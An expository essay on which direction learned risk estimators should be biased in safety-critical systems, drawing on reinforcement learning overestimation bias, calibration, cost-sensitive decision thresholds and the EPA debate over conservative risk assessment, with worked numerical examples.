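# Which way should learned risk estimators err in safety-critical systems?

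## What a learned risk estimator is and what it means for it to be biased

A learned risk estimator is a trained model that gives a numerical estimate of how good, harmful or dangerous a situation or action is. Another part of the system, or a person, then acts on that estimate. For example, a delivery robot takes the route with the fewest expected collisions, a doctor withholds a blood thinner from a patient with a high bleeding score, and a filter blocks a message to a chatbot. Because the model learned from a limited set of examples, its estimate is often somewhat wrong and can make a situation look safer or more dangerous than it is. Knowing this, designers often shift the estimate on purpose, mostly towards caution.

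The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which covers vehicles, robots and medical systems, defines risk as harm multiplied by probability. Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) defines it as the expected cost of harm, but uses the term only when the probabilities are known. When they are unknown, Varshney uses the term uncertainty, and defines safety as reducing both risk and uncertainty. A learned estimator involves both, because it outputs an estimate of risk and nobody fully knows the errors of its model.

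### Three estimators and the sign of their errors

A *value estimate* predicts the total future reward from a situation or action, so higher is better. For example, if a simulated two-legged robot earns points for walking forward, the value estimate for a stride predicts how many points the robot will earn from that stride onwards.

A *cost estimate* predicts total future harm, or whatever other total the designers want to limit, so higher is worse. If the same robot incurs one unit of cost per collision, the estimate predicts how many more collisions it will have. Researchers call the model that produces this estimate a *cost critic*.

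A *classifier* of danger outputs a probability between 0 and 1, for example the probability that a patient will bleed during a hospital stay.

Because the scales run in different directions, the word "overestimation" misleads anyone who moves between them.

| Estimator | A higher number means | Estimate too high | Estimate too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | better | optimistic error | pessimistic error |
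| Cost estimate | worse | pessimistic error | optimistic error |
| Probability of danger | more dangerous | pessimistic error | optimistic error |

An *optimistic error* makes things look better than they are, and a *pessimistic error* makes them look worse. The research literature mostly uses the terms overestimation and underestimation, and either can describe an optimistic error. For example, *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) sets out to limit the overestimation of values, while *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies the underestimation of costs as a key factor when systems break their safety limits during training.

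An error of a given size can also do more damage in a cost estimate than in a value estimate. Value estimates serve mainly to rank actions, and adding 50 to every one of them leaves the ranking unchanged, but a cost estimate is compared with a fixed limit. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains how this affects a common family of methods that use a penalty to weigh cost against reward. Training raises the penalty while the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 26 and the estimate is 24, the penalty falls when it should rise. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) draws the same contrast between rewards and costs. The contrast holds only if the error in the value estimates is the same for every action, because overestimating some actions more than others can change the ranking too.

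### Reinforcement learning and the update target

Value and cost estimates come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions. At each step the system observes its situation (the *state*), takes an action and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the immediate result was. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each state. The system learns by changing the policy to increase the total reward.

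Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the total is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a state is the average of G over many runs that start there and follow the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. Cost estimates commonly use the same discounting, so choosing γ is itself a safety decision. With γ = 0.95, a collision ten seconds away counts for about 0.6 percent of its undiscounted weight, even if the estimator makes no error.

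One way to learn a value is to let the system run to the end, add up the rewards and move the estimate towards the sum. Each sum contains many random rewards, so the results scatter widely, as Murphy notes, and no learning happens until the run is over. *Temporal-difference learning* needs only one step. It moves the estimate for the old state towards an *update target*:

target = r + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the model's current estimate for that state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the usual name, *bootstrapping*, for this method of updating estimates with other learned estimates.

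An error in one estimate therefore passes into others. Suppose V(s′) stays too high by 10, with γ = 0.99. The target for the state before it is then too high by 9.9, and the error ten steps back is still about 9. Small errors also add up. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a learned value approximates the expected discounted sum of future rewards minus the errors that remain after the updates. If every step leaves an optimistic error of 0.1, the value is too high by 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

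A system that takes the action with the highest estimate favours estimates that happen to be too high, so errors of random sign often don't cancel out. Wu and colleagues describe the reverse for costs, where the policy picks actions with low cost estimates and so favours estimates that are too low.

### Bias, scatter and lack of data

*Estimation bias* is the average difference between estimate and truth. *Variance* measures how far the estimates scatter around their own average. Suppose the true cost of a manoeuvre is 20, and an engineer trains a model three times on fresh data. If the three versions estimate 14, 15 and 16, the bias is −5 and the variance is low. If they estimate 10, 20 and 30, the bias is zero but the variance is high. The second model can still be unsafe, because the engineer will deploy only one version, and one of the three puts the cost at half its true value. Fujimoto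 and colleagues similarly note that an unbiased value estimate with high variance can still be too high in particular regions, which can harm the policy as a whole.

An estimate can be uncertain because the model has too little data (*epistemic* uncertainty) or because the world itself is variable (*aleatoric* uncertainty). The National Academies attribute epistemic uncertainty to insufficient data. They list noisy measurements, inconsistent labels and aspects of the environment that no sensor records as sources of aleatoric uncertainty. Their example is a vehicle whose cameras cannot see around a corner.

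Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model of the situation. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is treated as pure chance even though someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. *Position* (2025) considers a case in which only two models remain possible and each is completely certain of a different outcome. The epistemic uncertainty is large if measured by the models' disagreement but close to zero if measured by the number of models left.

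Anyone who plans to relax a margin as data accumulates faces a further difficulty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty remains no matter how much data is collected under the conditions of use, although a single observation of a different kind would remove it. For example, if a camera faces a wall, another year of footage will not show what is behind the wall, but one look from the other side will.

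In practice, epistemic uncertainty is usually measured with an *ensemble*, several models trained for the same task. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of neural networks that stand in for engineering simulations, describes the standard method, in which the models have the same design but start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread is the measure of uncertainty. Wu and colleagues train cost critics this way and use the average plus k times the standard deviation as an upper *confidence bound*. If five critics give 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 1.4, so with k = 2 the bound is about 12.8.

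If the true cost is 15, that cautious-looking bound is still optimistic. The formula cannot correct for a mistake that all five critics share, so close agreement within an ensemble is weak evidence of accuracy. The *Surrogates* study warns that members that arrive at highly correlated solutions have a narrow spread even when their common prediction is inaccurate.

### Calibration

For probabilities, the counterpart of an unbiased estimate is *calibration*, which means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models for heart surgery, gives an example: when a well-calibrated model assigns patients a 10 percent risk of death, about 10 percent of them die. A model can rank every patient correctly by risk and still assign probabilities that are all too high or all too low.

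The simplest check for bias compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of scores for patients around the time of surgery, describes models whose predictions are too extreme. They predict a risk close to 100 percent where the event occurs in 75 percent of patients, and close to zero where it occurs in 25 percent. The two errors may cancel in the average, in which case the check would miss that the models greatly underestimate the risk for the second group.

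*External validation and update of the International Medical Prevention Registry* evaluates a bleeding score for acutely ill hospital patients and shows that the direction of a score's error can depend on the outcome it predicts. The score predicted 1.69 times as many bleeds as occurred (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.05). This error is clearly pessimistic, and it can harm patients if doctors withhold useful drugs because of it. For major bleeding alone, the comparison of predicted with observed events suggested that the predictions were too low. A claim that an estimator "errs on the safe side" therefore needs to specify the outcome and the patients.

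Calibration is also a property of groups of predictions. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) explains that a well-calibrated model may output 70 percent for both an easy case and a hard one, and that calibration alone does not distinguish them. The National Academies also require calibration to hold in the actual scenario of use. If a component assigns a probability of 0.99 to a set of places where a pedestrian may go next, the set must contain the true destination 99 percent of the time in that scenario.

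### Misses, false alarms and the places for a margin

A system that acts on an estimate needs a *threshold*, the level of estimated danger at which it intervenes. A *miss* is a hazard it did not act on, and a *false alarm* is an intervention when there was no hazard. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms. The number of each also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are hazardous. Suppose 10 cases in 10,000 are hazardous, and the system catches 9 of them while stopping 1 percent of the harmless ones. It produces one miss and about 100 false alarms.

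Engineers have long added allowances for what they do not know. Varshney distinguishes the safety factor, which is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load it was designed for, from the safety margin, which is the difference between those loads. In a system with a learned estimator, a *margin* (any deliberate allowance on the cautious side) can be built into the estimate, the threshold or the action.

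A margin in the estimate changes the estimated value itself. For example, Fujimoto and colleagues train two value models and use the smaller of their estimates in the update target, and Wu and colleagues use an upper confidence bound on cost.

Adding a margin to the threshold makes the system intervene earlier without changing the risk estimate. The National Academies, for example, discuss a detector that checks whether a machine has left the conditions it was designed for. Its designers must choose an operating point that catches essentially all departures at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

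A margin in the action changes what the system does when it is unsure. If a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies recommend slowing down and moving closer, which may allow the system to identify it, and keeping well away from anything unfamiliar that looks able to move. The system can also hand the case to a person. Varshney warns that distance from the classifier's decision boundary is a poor measure of confidence where training data are absent, and that rare combinations of features should always go to a human.

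Sometimes a safety margin has the same effect whether it is applied to the estimate or to the threshold. Adding 0.1 to every probability and intervening at 0.5 is equivalent to leaving the probabilities alone and intervening at 0.4. A team that does both doubles its margin, which can happen by accident when different people manage the model and the threshold. The two approaches are no longer equivalent when the margin varies from case to case, as it does with an ensemble, or when the estimate is also used to compute an update target. In the second case, a cautious threshold may come too late, because optimistic errors have already shaped the policy.

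Wu and colleagues note that pessimism also has a drawback, because inflated cost estimates shrink the set of policies the system may consider and can exclude good ones. So a designer has to decide when to bias an estimate, in which direction, and by how much. One defensible answer is never to bias it and instead keep it as accurate as possible, being cautious only in setting the decision threshold, based on how harmful each kind of error is. This answer is strongest for a classifier whose output goes straight to a decision, and weakest for a value or cost estimate that the system is still learning from.

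## Weighing the two errors and deciding where caution belongs

If designers keep the estimate accurate and put the caution into the threshold, they need a rule for setting that threshold. The standard rule compares the expected loss from intervening with the expected loss from doing nothing.

### The threshold that follows from the costs

Let p be the probability that a case is hazardous. If the system intervenes, it makes an error only when the case is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. If it does nothing, it makes an error only when the case is hazardous, so the expected cost is p × C_miss. Assuming that correct decisions cost nothing, intervening is at least as cheap as doing nothing when

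(1 − p) × C_false alarm ≤ p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

This threshold comes from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). It depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, and if a miss is nine times as bad, it is 10 percent.

Correct decisions can have costs too, and Elkan's general formula allows for them. C_false alarm is then the extra cost of intervening in a harmless case instead of leaving it alone, and C_miss is the extra cost of leaving a hazardous case alone instead of intervening. Suppose a miss does 500 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. If the intervention prevents all of the harm, the threshold is about 0.2 percent. If it prevents only half, C_miss falls to 250 and the threshold doubles to about 0.4 percent. A team that overestimates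 how much harm its intervention prevents will therefore set the threshold too low and intervene too often.

The threshold can also differ from case to case. Elkan gives the example of a bank that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, loses the whole amount by approving a fraud and earns 2 percent by approving a legitimate payment. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15 percent and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4 percent, even though most of the payments it refuses will be legitimate.

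Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are hazardous and a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for raising an alarm is then 1/501, or about 0.2 percent. Suppose also that a calibrated estimator sorts the cases into four groups.

| Estimated risk | Cases | Hazards | Decision at 0.2% | Decision if every estimate is five times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1,000 | 60 | intervene | intervene |
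| 0.5% | 4,000 | 20 | intervene | intervene |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 15 | leave alone | intervene |
| 0.006% | 80,000 | 5 | leave alone | leave alone |

With accurate estimates, the system intervenes 5,000 times. It catches 80 hazards, misses 20 and raises 4,920 false alarms. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit and a miss as 500, the total loss is 20 × 500 + 4,920 = 14,920 units. Elkan points out that standard learning methods, which aim for accuracy, implicitly use a threshold of 50 percent. With that threshold, the system would never intervene, and the 100 misses would bring the total loss to 50,000 units.

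The rule needs calibrated probabilities. Jakaite and Schetinin (2026), in *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees*, illustrate this with the detection of osteoarthritis. They assign a miss twice the loss of a false alarm, which puts the threshold at one third, and consider three equally large groups of patients with true risks of 15, 40 and 75 percent. Lowering the threshold from one half to one third reduces the expected loss per patient from 0.450 to 0.383, because the middle group now gets a positive diagnosis. But an overconfident model, one that pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1, would put the middle group's risk at 23 percent, which is below one third, so the lower threshold would bring no benefit.

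Jakaite and Schetinin also show that an estimation error adds no loss if the estimate and the true probability are on the same side of the threshold. If they are on opposite sides, the error adds a loss of (C_false alarm + C_miss) multiplied by the distance from the true probability to the threshold. A designer with limited test data should therefore check calibration near the threshold first.

### Counting caution twice

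Suppose someone multiplies every estimate by five, to be safe, and leaves the threshold at 0.2 percent. The system then intervenes whenever the true probability is above about 0.04 percent. That would be the right threshold if a miss were about 2,500 times as bad as a false alarm, but the team had settled on 500.

In the example, the 15,000 cases with a true risk of 0.1 percent now have an estimated risk of 0.5 percent, so the system intervenes in all of them. It catches 15 more hazards and raises 14,985 more false alarms, or 999 for each extra hazard caught. The total loss rises from 14,920 to 22,405 units because the team built caution into both the threshold and the estimate.

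A team that thinks a miss is 2,500 times as bad as a false alarm can get exactly the same interventions by lowering the threshold to 0.04 percent. That lets colleagues, managers and regulators see the ratio and argue about it.

Caution can also enter through the training data, where it is harder to notice. Engineers often discard some of the harmless examples to give the hazardous ones more weight in training. Elkan shows that keeping one harmless example in 500 makes a method with a built-in threshold of 50 percent behave as if the threshold were 0.2 percent. In the example above, that means training on 100 hazardous cases and about 200 harmless ones. The resulting probabilities already reflect how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a second engineer mistakes them for ordinary probabilities and applies the 0.2 percent threshold, the system will act as if a miss were 500 × 500 =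 250,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

Elkan also derives a correction that converts such probabilities back to the true base rate. If half the training cases were hazardous and the model outputs 90 percent, the corrected probability at a base rate of 0.1 percent is about 0.9 percent. The correction assumes that the cases seen in training and in use differ only in the proportion that are hazardous. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs of errors only when making the decision, partly because rebalancing has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn.

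### The case for unbiased estimates

American regulators argued about where to put caution long before machine learning was widely used. In the 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated cancer risks through a long series of assumptions, and usually chose the ones that gave higher risks. It often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. It calculated the greatest individual risk by assuming that someone spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. It scaled doses from mice to people by surface area rather than by weight, which raised the estimate about thirteenfold. Officials rarely saw any figure other than the resulting "plausible upper bound".

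Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, argue that this practice wastes money and may even increase total risk. One of their objections is that small allowances multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and the analyst sets each at twice its expected value, the estimate is 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk. For the dry-cleaning solvent perchloroethylene, decision analysts considered just two possible values for each of three factors, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

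The same thing happens to percentiles. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) shows that if an analyst sets each of several independent factors at a high percentile and multiplies them, the product lies at an even higher percentile. If three factors are *lognormal*, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and have the same spread, then each factor's 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above its median on the logarithmic scale. The three distances add up to 4.935. But independent variations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √3, or about 1.73, times that of one factor. The product is therefore 4.935 / 1.73 = 2.85 standard deviations above its median, at about the 99.8th percentile.

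Setting each factor at its 95th percentile leaves about a 0.2 percent chance that the estimate is too low, not the 5 percent the analyst assumes. The product reaches its 95th percentile when each factor is at about its 83rd. The effect is weaker if the factors tend to be high together, and it disappears if they always rise and fall in step.

In a driving system, one team might estimate the probability that a pedestrian steps out, another the probability that the car cannot stop, and a third the severity of the injury. If each team passes on an upper confidence bound, nobody has chosen the margin on the product of the three. Something similar happened in Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up contaminated land. The EPA had decided that no more than 5 to 10 percent of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above its goal. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in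 Superfund risk assessments* argues that the methods and exposure factors specified in the agency's own guidance distorted this aim.

Nichols and Zeckhauser's more serious objection is that cautious estimates can put risks in the wrong order. If every estimate were ten times too high, comparisons between them would still be sound, but the exaggeration is usually larger when the analyst knows less. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, and the estimate for A is twice the truth while the estimate for B is ten times the truth. B will appear two and a half times as dangerous as A. If officials ban B and people switch to A, the ban increases the harm.

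Caution can lead to the worse option even in a single choice. In another of their examples, chemical A causes cancer in 1 person in 10,000 each year. Chemical B has a 95 percent chance of being harmless and a 5 percent chance of causing cancer in 1 person in 1,000. The upper bound for B is ten times the risk of A, so a cautious analyst would pick A. But the overall risk from B is 5 percent of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, half the risk of A. Risk aversion does not justify picking A, because the only possible outcomes with either chemical are cancer and no cancer. A robot could make the same mistake if it avoided a route only because the models in its ensemble gave different risk estimates for it.

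Nichols and Zeckhauser propose averaging the possible risks, weighting each by the probability that it is correct. If scientists think there is a 90 percent chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000. That is about a fifth of the upper bound and nearly twice the most likely value. If the public especially dreads cancer, officials can give a cancer death more weight when they decide, but they should not raise their estimate of how likely it is. In a system with a learned estimator, that extra weight belongs in C_miss. Nichols and Zeckhauser also expect officials who discover that estimates are inflated to start discounting them, which would remove the protection the margin was meant to provide.

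### Finkel's defence of prudent estimates

Adam Finkel, a risk analyst, replied to critics of the EPA's methods in an article adapted from a 1989 law journal paper. Finkel accepts that inconsistent caution distorts comparisons, but argues that "best estimates" are not neutral because they too contain an unstated judgment about how bad it is to err in each direction. He developed the argument in the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (1994), writing for the members of a divided committee who wanted regulators to start from the most cautious assumption that scientists find plausible.

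The mathematical part of the defence is that uncertainty about risk is skewed. A risk cannot fall below zero but can be many times larger than expected, and the few very high values pull up the average. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about one home in five exceeded it. Suppose the median estimate of a risk is X and the standard error is a factor of 10 in either direction. The average is then 14X and the 90th percentile is 19X, so a 90th-percentile estimate sounds very cautious but is not far above the average.

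This is a good argument against using the median or the most likely value, but not against Nichols and Zeckhauser, who also recommend the average. The choice between median and average matters for ensembles. If four models put the probability of a collision at 0.01 percent and a fifth puts it at 1.5 percent, the median is 0.01 percent but the average is 0.31 percent, which is above the 0.2 percent threshold. An engineer who discards the fifth model as an outlier lowers the average to 0.01 percent, perhaps without meaning to make the system less cautious.

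Finkel also uses skewness to answer the objection that conservative estimates compound when multiplied. If the 95th percentile of each factor is at or below its average, multiplying several of these percentiles does not exaggerate the expected risk. This is correct, but lognormal factors meet that condition only with a standard error of about 27-fold in either direction. With a twofold standard error, the 95th percentile is about 2.5 times the average, and multiplying three such percentiles overstates the expected risk about fifteenfold. Estimates of cancer risk can be uncertain enough to meet the condition. Finkel cites a calculation in which sampling error alone spreads a chemical's estimated potency over five orders of magnitude. A component with thousands of relevant test cases will seldom be so uncertain, so Nichols and Zeckhauser's warning still applies to it.

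Finkel's strongest practical point is that people who are given a central estimate and expected to add a margin afterwards cannot know how large to make it, because the estimate does not show the worst plausible case. A standard safety factor would protect far too much in some cases and far too little in others. Likewise, an engineer who sees only "0.1 percent" cannot tell whether five models agreed on that figure or one of them estimated 0.5 percent.

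Other members of the committee replied in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment* that the decision maker should see the whole range of possibilities, with their probabilities, because otherwise whoever picks the cautious assumptions in effect makes the policy. Both sides use a trip to the airport as an example. Finkel observes that a traveller who might meet either no queue or a 20-minute queue will allow for more than the average wait, since arriving late is much worse than arriving early. The other members reply that the traveller would rather hear that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, that there is a 20 percent chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes, and that the chance of needing more than an hour is below 5 percent.

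The reply is more convincing. An unpadded forecast is useful both to someone with a flight every hour and to someone catching the last flight of the day, whereas a padded estimate suits only one of them. The two positions are close in any case, because Finkel had already proposed in 1989 to replace single figures with descriptions of the uncertainty and then choose the degree of caution openly. One example was the solvent methylene chloride. The EPA had lowered its estimate of the chemical's potency ninefold, but an analysis of the uncertainty showed that an estimate at the 95th percentile might have needed to rise by half.

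A harder objection for Nichols and Zeckhauser is that cautious assumptions may make up for hazards the analysts left out. Finkel mentions the vapours people inhale while showering and the wide differences in susceptibility to cancer. Researchers could compare predictions from animal studies with cancer rates in people for about two dozen substances, and one group found that the cautious methods matched those rates fairly well on average. If caution does offset omissions, removing it from one step could make the whole estimate optimistic. But there is no reason to expect two unrelated errors to be the same size for each substance. It is safer to test the final estimate against outcomes before changing any single step.

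### When a biased estimate can be defended

Whether cautious assumptions protect people depends on the circumstances, according to the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*. It describes Talbot Page's 1978 argument that society should balance the consequences and probabilities of both errors instead of trying to eliminate one of them. Where a substance could do far more harm than good, Page would treat it as hazardous if there were even a reasonable doubt about its safety. This sets a very low threshold without inflating the risk estimate. A designer who wants to bias the estimate itself has to show why changing the threshold would not be enough.

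#### Someone else fixes the threshold

A purchased product, a regulation or a contract may fix the threshold. If it is fixed at 1 percent but weighing the two errors gives 0.2 percent, multiplying the estimates by five produces the right decisions. Elkan's method of discarding harmless examples has the same effect for a learning method whose threshold is fixed at 50 percent.

The adjusted number is no longer a probability, so the designer should label it as a score and keep the original estimate too. Otherwise another system may use the score in an expected-cost calculation, or someone may later lower the threshold to 0.2 percent without knowing that the estimates already include the margin.

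#### An optimiser searches for the errors

The tendency to pick options whose costs are underestimated grows with the number of options. Suppose ten routes all have a true cost of 20, and the estimates are unbiased but have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest estimate will be about 12.3 on average, or about 7.5 with a hundred routes. Choosing the route with the lowest estimate therefore means relying on an estimate that is far too low, even though each estimate was unbiased before the choice.

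Raising the estimates here can make the system more accurate, because it reduces the optimistic error for the route the system will take, even though it introduces a pessimistic error on average over all the routes. Adding the same amount to every estimate won't change which route the system chooses, so the increase has to be larger where the estimate is less certain, as it is with an upper confidence bound.

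This seems to conflict with the example of the two chemicals, where penalising uncertainty led to the more dangerous choice. But that example assumed the probabilities for chemical B were correct, and nobody had searched through many chemicals for the one that looked safest. In principle, an estimator that combined each noisy estimate with accurate information about how costs usually vary would already correct for results that look too good, and would need no further penalty. Learned estimators seldom include such information, and when their outputs also serve as training targets, the optimistic errors spread before any threshold applies. This is the best reason for building pessimism into the estimates used in reinforcement learning.

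#### Nobody can calibrate the estimate where it matters

Suppose a system has met 1,000 cases of a certain kind without a hazard. A true hazard rate of 0.3 percent would still produce that result about 5 percent of the time. If the system should intervene once the rate reaches 0.2 percent, it would need about 1,500 cases without a hazard to conclude, with the same confidence, that it doesn't have to. Many rare situations will never occur that often.

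A system that acts on an upper bound of 0.3 percent would intervene, while one that acts on an average might not. If the analyst starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, the expected rate after 1,000 harmless cases is about 0.1 percent. That figure depends on the starting assumption, which the data cannot settle. Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that there is no objective way to assign probabilities for some steps in a cancer estimate, and would ask several experts for their judgment. Finkel would keep the most cautious plausible assumption until there is a scientific consensus for changing it.

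Either approach is defensible if the designer records the assumption and says what evidence would change it. Estimates for formaldehyde show how much new evidence can matter. The upper bound on the cancer risk at one part per million fell from 1.6 in 100 to 2.8 in 1,000 after researchers used measurements of how much of the chemical reached the tissues of rats, and to 3.3 in 10,000 after they used measurements from monkeys. The committee members who opposed Finkel feared that a high standard for new evidence would discourage such research. Finkel thought scientists already put more effort into testing whether risks are lower than assumed, so a cautious starting point would make good use of their work.

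Both sides accept cautious estimates for screening. If an estimate is used only to decide whether a case gets a closer look, an overestimate leads to one extra examination, which can correct the error. A model that takes little compute and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one can be biased high for the same reason, provided the second model does not use the first one's output as a calibrated probability.

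#### The loss is irreversible

Irreversibility alone is a weak reason to bias an estimate. If an accident would destroy a robot, the designer can include the loss of the robot and everything it could have done afterwards in C_miss, which lowers the threshold.

But the formula leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the probability of a hazard is 0.1 percent, a miss carries a loss of 500 units, and a false alarm carries a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.5 units for going ahead and about 1 for intervening, so the system should go ahead. But if another sensor reading would reveal whether the hazard is present, at a loss of 0.2 units, taking the reading first is better than either. The system can reach this conclusion using the accurate probability, without overestimating the risk.

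Jakaite and Schetinin propose a more general criterion, which subtracts a penalty from the value of irreversible actions. The penalty grows with the uncertainty about which model is right. Because it applies to the action, the estimate of risk can stay accurate. They also estimate how many observations are needed before the penalty can be dropped. For one part of the knee in their osteoarthritis data, they estimated about 40, and the data set had exactly 40.

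Pessimism can still be justified in systems that learn during operation. A system that wrongly classifies a situation as safe will enter it and discover the error, which is tolerable if the harm is minor but not if someone dies. The opposite error can last indefinitely, because a system that avoids a situation never collects the data that would show it to be harmless. Designers who choose pessimism to avoid fatal errors therefore need another source of evidence, such as simulation or supervised trials.

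### When the cautious action is itself dangerous

In many systems, a false alarm can injure someone as well as cause nuisance or expense. A doctor who withholds a blood thinner because a risk score overestimates the chance of bleeding leaves the patient at risk of clots, and a car that brakes when there is no hazard may be hit from behind.

Suppose that failing to brake for a real obstacle causes an injury half the time, and that braking for a real obstacle prevents it. On an empty motorway, an unnecessary emergency stop causes an injury once in 1,000 times, so braking leads to fewer expected injuries when the probability of an obstacle is above about 0.2 percent. With a lorry close behind, an unnecessary stop might cause an injury once in 20 times, which raises this threshold to about 9 percent. If the true probability of an obstacle is 2 percent, braking in front of the lorry leads to 0.049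 expected injuries and driving on leads to 0.01. An estimator that overstates the probability fivefold would report 10 percent and make the car brake, causing about five times as many expected injuries as driving on.

In such cases neither direction is the cautious one. The designer has to estimate the harm from intervening as carefully as the harm from not intervening, and by comparable methods. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe how the EPA did not do this when it tightened the limit on lead in petrol in 1985. The agency expected the reduction to bring 150,000 children below potentially hazardous blood lead levels, and possibly to prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease among middle-aged men. Critics objected that petrol with less lead would probably contain more benzene, which causes cancer.

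The two risk estimates were not comparable. For benzene, the agency took studies of workers exposed to several hundred parts per million, extrapolated in a straight line to levels of a few parts per billion, and applied the result to the whole population. For lead, it counted only effects that researchers had documented at or near current levels of exposure, and its estimate for adults covered only white men aged 40 to 59. The comparison therefore exaggerated the danger of acting and understated the danger of doing nothing.

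The benzene estimate did not stop the new limit, because even the inflated figure was fewer than four cancer cases a year from service stations. Further analysis indicated that reducing lead would probably lower benzene emissions overall, since fewer drivers would ruin their catalytic converters with leaded petrol.

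## Finding out which way an estimator already errs

The EPA's benzene figure was too high because officials had chosen cautious assumptions. A learned estimator can be just as biased even if nobody chose the bias. The bias may come from how the system uses its estimates, from a shortage of hazards in the data, or from how people collected and prepared the data. A designer who adds a margin without knowing about this bias may double an existing pessimistic error or only partly cancel an optimistic one.

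| Cause | Usual direction |
|---|---|
| The system picks the highest value or the lowest cost among noisy estimates | optimistic |
| The data contain few hazards | optimistic for most cases, often pessimistic for the riskiest |
| Engineers train on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless cases | pessimistic |
| The model is overconfident | optimistic for low estimates of danger, pessimistic for high ones |
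| Treatment prevented the harm in the records | optimistic, mostly for the most dangerous cases |

### Picking the option that looks best

Picking the best-looking of several noisy estimates produces an optimistic error, as in the earlier example of the ten routes, and the error grows with the number of options. Suppose several actions are equally good and their value estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1. With two actions, the estimates differ by 1.13 on average, so the higher one is too high by half of that, or 0.56. The highest of five is too high by 1.16 on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54.

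When a system picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, that estimate is too low by the same amounts, so selecting on either value or cost produces optimistic errors. Many systems use both, for example by subtracting estimated cost from estimated value. If both estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 and ten actions are equally good, the chosen action's estimated value will be about 1.09 too high and its estimated cost about 1.09 too low. If the system ignores cost when choosing, independent errors in the cost estimates stay unbiased.

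Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed what this does to *Q-learning*, a method that learns a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. Its update target is

target = r + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

The bias therefore enters at every update. Thrun and Schwartz assumed that errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε. If all n actions in the next state are equally good, the target is then too high by an average of

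γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The bias is zero if one action is so much better than the rest that its error range does not overlap with any other action's. They expected navigation to be far from this case, because many movements lead to almost equally good places, and games to be closer to it, because few moves are good.

Even a small bias can prevent learning. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 at its goal, has five actions and discounts by 0.95 per step, with ε = 0.1. A state one step further from the goal should be worth 5 percent less. But if the next state has a value of 1, the bias adds 0.067 to it and the target becomes 0.95 × (1 + 0.067) = 1.013, so moving away from the goal looks like an improvement. In Thrun and Schwartz's experiments with a simulated robot that had to get round an obstacle, learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. With one type of network, learned values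 were often too high by 10 or more, although no reward was larger than 1.

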